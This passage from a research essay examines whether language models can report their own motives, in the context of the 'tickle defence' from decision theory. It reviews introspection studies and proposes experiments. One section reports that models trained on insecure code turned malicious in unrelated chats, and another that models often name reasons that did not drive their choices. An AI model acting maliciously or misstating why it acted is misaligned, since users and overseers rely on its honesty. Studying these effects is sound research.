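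Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of evidence that models monitor their own states. In the first, models had learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better. In the second, models had to detect that someone had altered their activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and four open models often mistook this for an alteration. The models could detect something unusual without identifying its cause. Singh and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not establish that models monitor their own states. A model might still be able to represent that it guessed, but there is little reason to assume that it does.

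### Can a model report its motives?

Eells's version of the defence requires agents to know their beliefs and desires. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that trained versions of GPT-4o could describe tendencies that no training example had named. One version was trained on 500 multiple-choice questions in which it always took the riskier option, without the use of words such as "risk". Asked for one word to describe its attitude to risk, it answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. A version trained to take the safer option always answered "cautious".

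The models had no examples of their choices in the context, so they must have learned something lasting about their behaviour. But when Betley and colleagues asked about a user's friend Lucy, the model trained on risky choices described her as somewhat risk-seeking too, so this knowledge was not specific to the models themselves. Adding training examples in which other people made ordinary choices almost eliminated this mistake.

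Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, produced similar self-descriptions by making a very small change to a model's weights. Adding a single pattern to the activations reproduced nearly all of the trained behaviour. The model's ability to describe itself was limited to particular domains. Perhaps one simple feature makes a model both choose risky options and call itself bold, without the model examining its motives. An accurate self-description could still be useful for the tickle defence, but knowing that one is generally bold is much less informative than knowing why one made a particular choice.

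Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had a low, medium or high level of each of four attributes, such as safety and effectiveness. From 4,800 answers per model and topic, they estimated how much weight the model gave each attribute. These weights correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the models chose fairly systematically. But the models named the attribute that best explained their predicted choice only 61.0% of the time.

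Some of these mismatches may be near ties. They occurred in 42% of choices where the two most important attributes had similar weight, compared with 11% where one clearly dominated. But in many cases the model gave the wrong reason. When the researchers removed one attribute at a time in 314 mismatches, removing the attribute they had estimated to matter most changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%.

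Reasoning beforehand improved the match for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B on all three topics, but reduced it for Ministral-3-14B. All four are small models, and the choices were artificial, so larger models may do better. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which people, too, confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices. In the smoking example, a woman had to be about 98% sure of her craving for smoking to be the better choice under EDT. The 61% accuracy is a different measure, but it is not evidence that models know their motives that well.

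### Does stating the cause of an output help?

If a model can't determine how its output arose, someone could add that information to the context, for example by stating "a coin decided this answer". The model could then use the statement as an observation.

The essays about Putin are the closest test so far. When Lehr and colleagues ordered GPT-4o to write an essay, the order fully explained which side the essay took, but it only partly reduced the shift in GPT-4o's ratings. Cummins and colleagues attribute the results to the essay's influence as part of the context, not to cognitive dissonance. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say in *Reply to Cummins et al* that new data refute this explanation. Stating the cause therefore seems to have some effect, but far less than it should have on an agent that drew the right conclusion from it. Similarly, a draft solution still misled models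 that had been told it was wrong.

Training offers a partial analogy. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally a model learns both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction had already accounted for the Spanish, so the model didn't learn it as a general habit.

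Tan and colleagues used the same method to reduce a more serious side effect. A model trained to write insecure code can become malicious in unrelated conversations. Adding an instruction to the training prompts that described the model as "a malicious, evil assistant" made it much less malicious when tested without that instruction. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar prompt that only mentioned writing code did not. The researchers suggest that the instruction explains away the bad intent the model would otherwise infer from the examples. This would make the examples less surprising, so training on them would change the model's general behaviour less.

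Similarly, an observer who learns that an employer ordered an essay stops treating it as evidence of the writer's opinion. But inoculation prompting changes the model's weights during training, whereas the tickle defence concerns what an agent believes about a choice it has just made. Researchers also supplied the training answers, so these were not the model's own choices. The protection was incomplete too, since prompts such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out malicious behaviour after training. The method therefore makes it plausible that models can discount an output when the text explains it, but it does not show that they do so for their own guesses.

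### Rival explanations

Several other explanations fit much of the evidence without requiring a model to know its motives. A model may have learned which facts usually go with which statements, as in auto-suggestive delusion. It may copy earlier text, or it may imitate people, who tend to stay consistent with what they have said. These explanations make different predictions about a guess in the two-box game.

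| What the model does | After a guess with no stated cause | If the text says that a coin decided | If an informed user made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows how its output arose | No update | No update | Updates |
| Applies learned correlations | Updates | Updates less, if it learned from similar cases | Updates |
| Copies earlier text | Favours the box already named | Still favours it | Still favours it |
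| Imitates human consistency | Stands by its choice | Stands by it less | Is less committed to it |

Copying best explains why small models repeat an answer they have seen many times, but it can't explain why a "yes" to one question often makes "yes" less likely for another. Learned correlations could explain both this and GPT-4o's sensitivity to whether it had a choice. Imitating human consistency could also explain that sensitivity. Such imitation relies on learned correlations too, but between a person's earlier and later statements rather than between statements and the world.

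The size of a shift can't show which psychological account is right either. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, a 2026 paper, describes language-model actors that followed three theories of why people change their attitudes. All three kinds of actor reproduced the shifts found in three classic experiments, as well as the results of versions in which participants first affirmed a personal value, which normally weakens the shift in people. A model that shifts its opinion after writing an essay could therefore be doing what any of the three theories describes.

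Opinions learned from text explain language models' answers to famous decision problems better than the tickle defence does. When a model chooses to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, its answer matches the tickle defence's conclusion, but the model can give that answer without having a craving or knowing its own motives.

These results give little support to the tickle defence as an explanation of current models' behaviour. The way models produce their outputs fits the defence, but their continuations often don't reflect this. Learned correlations and copying explain more of what researchers have observed, and their relative importance probably varies between models and tasks.

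### An experiment that could decide

To test the defence directly, researchers could teach a model the game with tips and then let it play without one. After each choice, and before the box opened, they would measure the probability that the model gave to finding the prize there. They would vary three things separately:

- *The stated cause.* The text could give no cause, attribute the choice to a coin, or attribute it to a tip that was right 90% of the time.
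- *The author.* The model could make the choice itself, the researchers could write it in the model's turn, or a user could make it.
- *The sampler's randomness.* The program could take the model's most probable box, sample from the model's probabilities, or ignore them and pick either box with equal probability.

In ordinary use these factors change together, because text in a model's own turn usually comes from its own sampler and fits its predictions. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) varies the attributed source by planting an opinion and attributing it to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. But the planted opinion is always fabricated, so a full test would also need choices that the model had really made.

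The equal draw would show whether a model's confidence in an output depends only on how well the output fits its prediction. Suppose the model gives box 1 a slightly higher probability without any evidence for it. If its confidence were high after the program picked box 1 but not after the program picked box 2, that confidence would be based on fit, since neither choice was informed. A model that treated both choices as guesses would give each a 0.5 probability of being correct.

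The researchers would need some controls. To rule out copying, they could ask how much the model would pay to open the box instead of asking it to name a box again. They should also use several system prompts, because in one model Armstrong found that changing only the system prompt reversed the effect of an earlier answer. Games with a real tip would test whether the model could reach a probability of 0.9 when that was correct.

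The researchers could then train the model to predict its own choices, as Binder and colleagues did, and repeat the test. If a lack of self-knowledge causes the model's mistaken confidence, that confidence should fall. The training must not reveal where the prizes were, because a model can learn how often its guesses succeed from the results alone.

Another test would show whether the defence describes how models choose. Researchers could run the trading game 1,000 times to estimate p, then tell the model the result. If the two instances used separate random numbers, a follower of EDT who had been very unsure of p might hold before learning it but should slash afterwards. If the researchers then said that the instances shared random numbers, the follower of EDT should hold again. A follower of CDT would slash every time, and a model that had simply learned to cooperate with copies would hold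 every time.

Telling a model how often it holds may change how often it holds, so the stated figure would have to be true of the prompt that contains it. Suppose researchers found a prompt which accurately stated that the model held in 99% of runs, with separate random numbers. If the model believed this, EDT and CDT would both recommend slashing, for an expected 1.98 points instead of 0.98, so a model that still held would be following neither theory.
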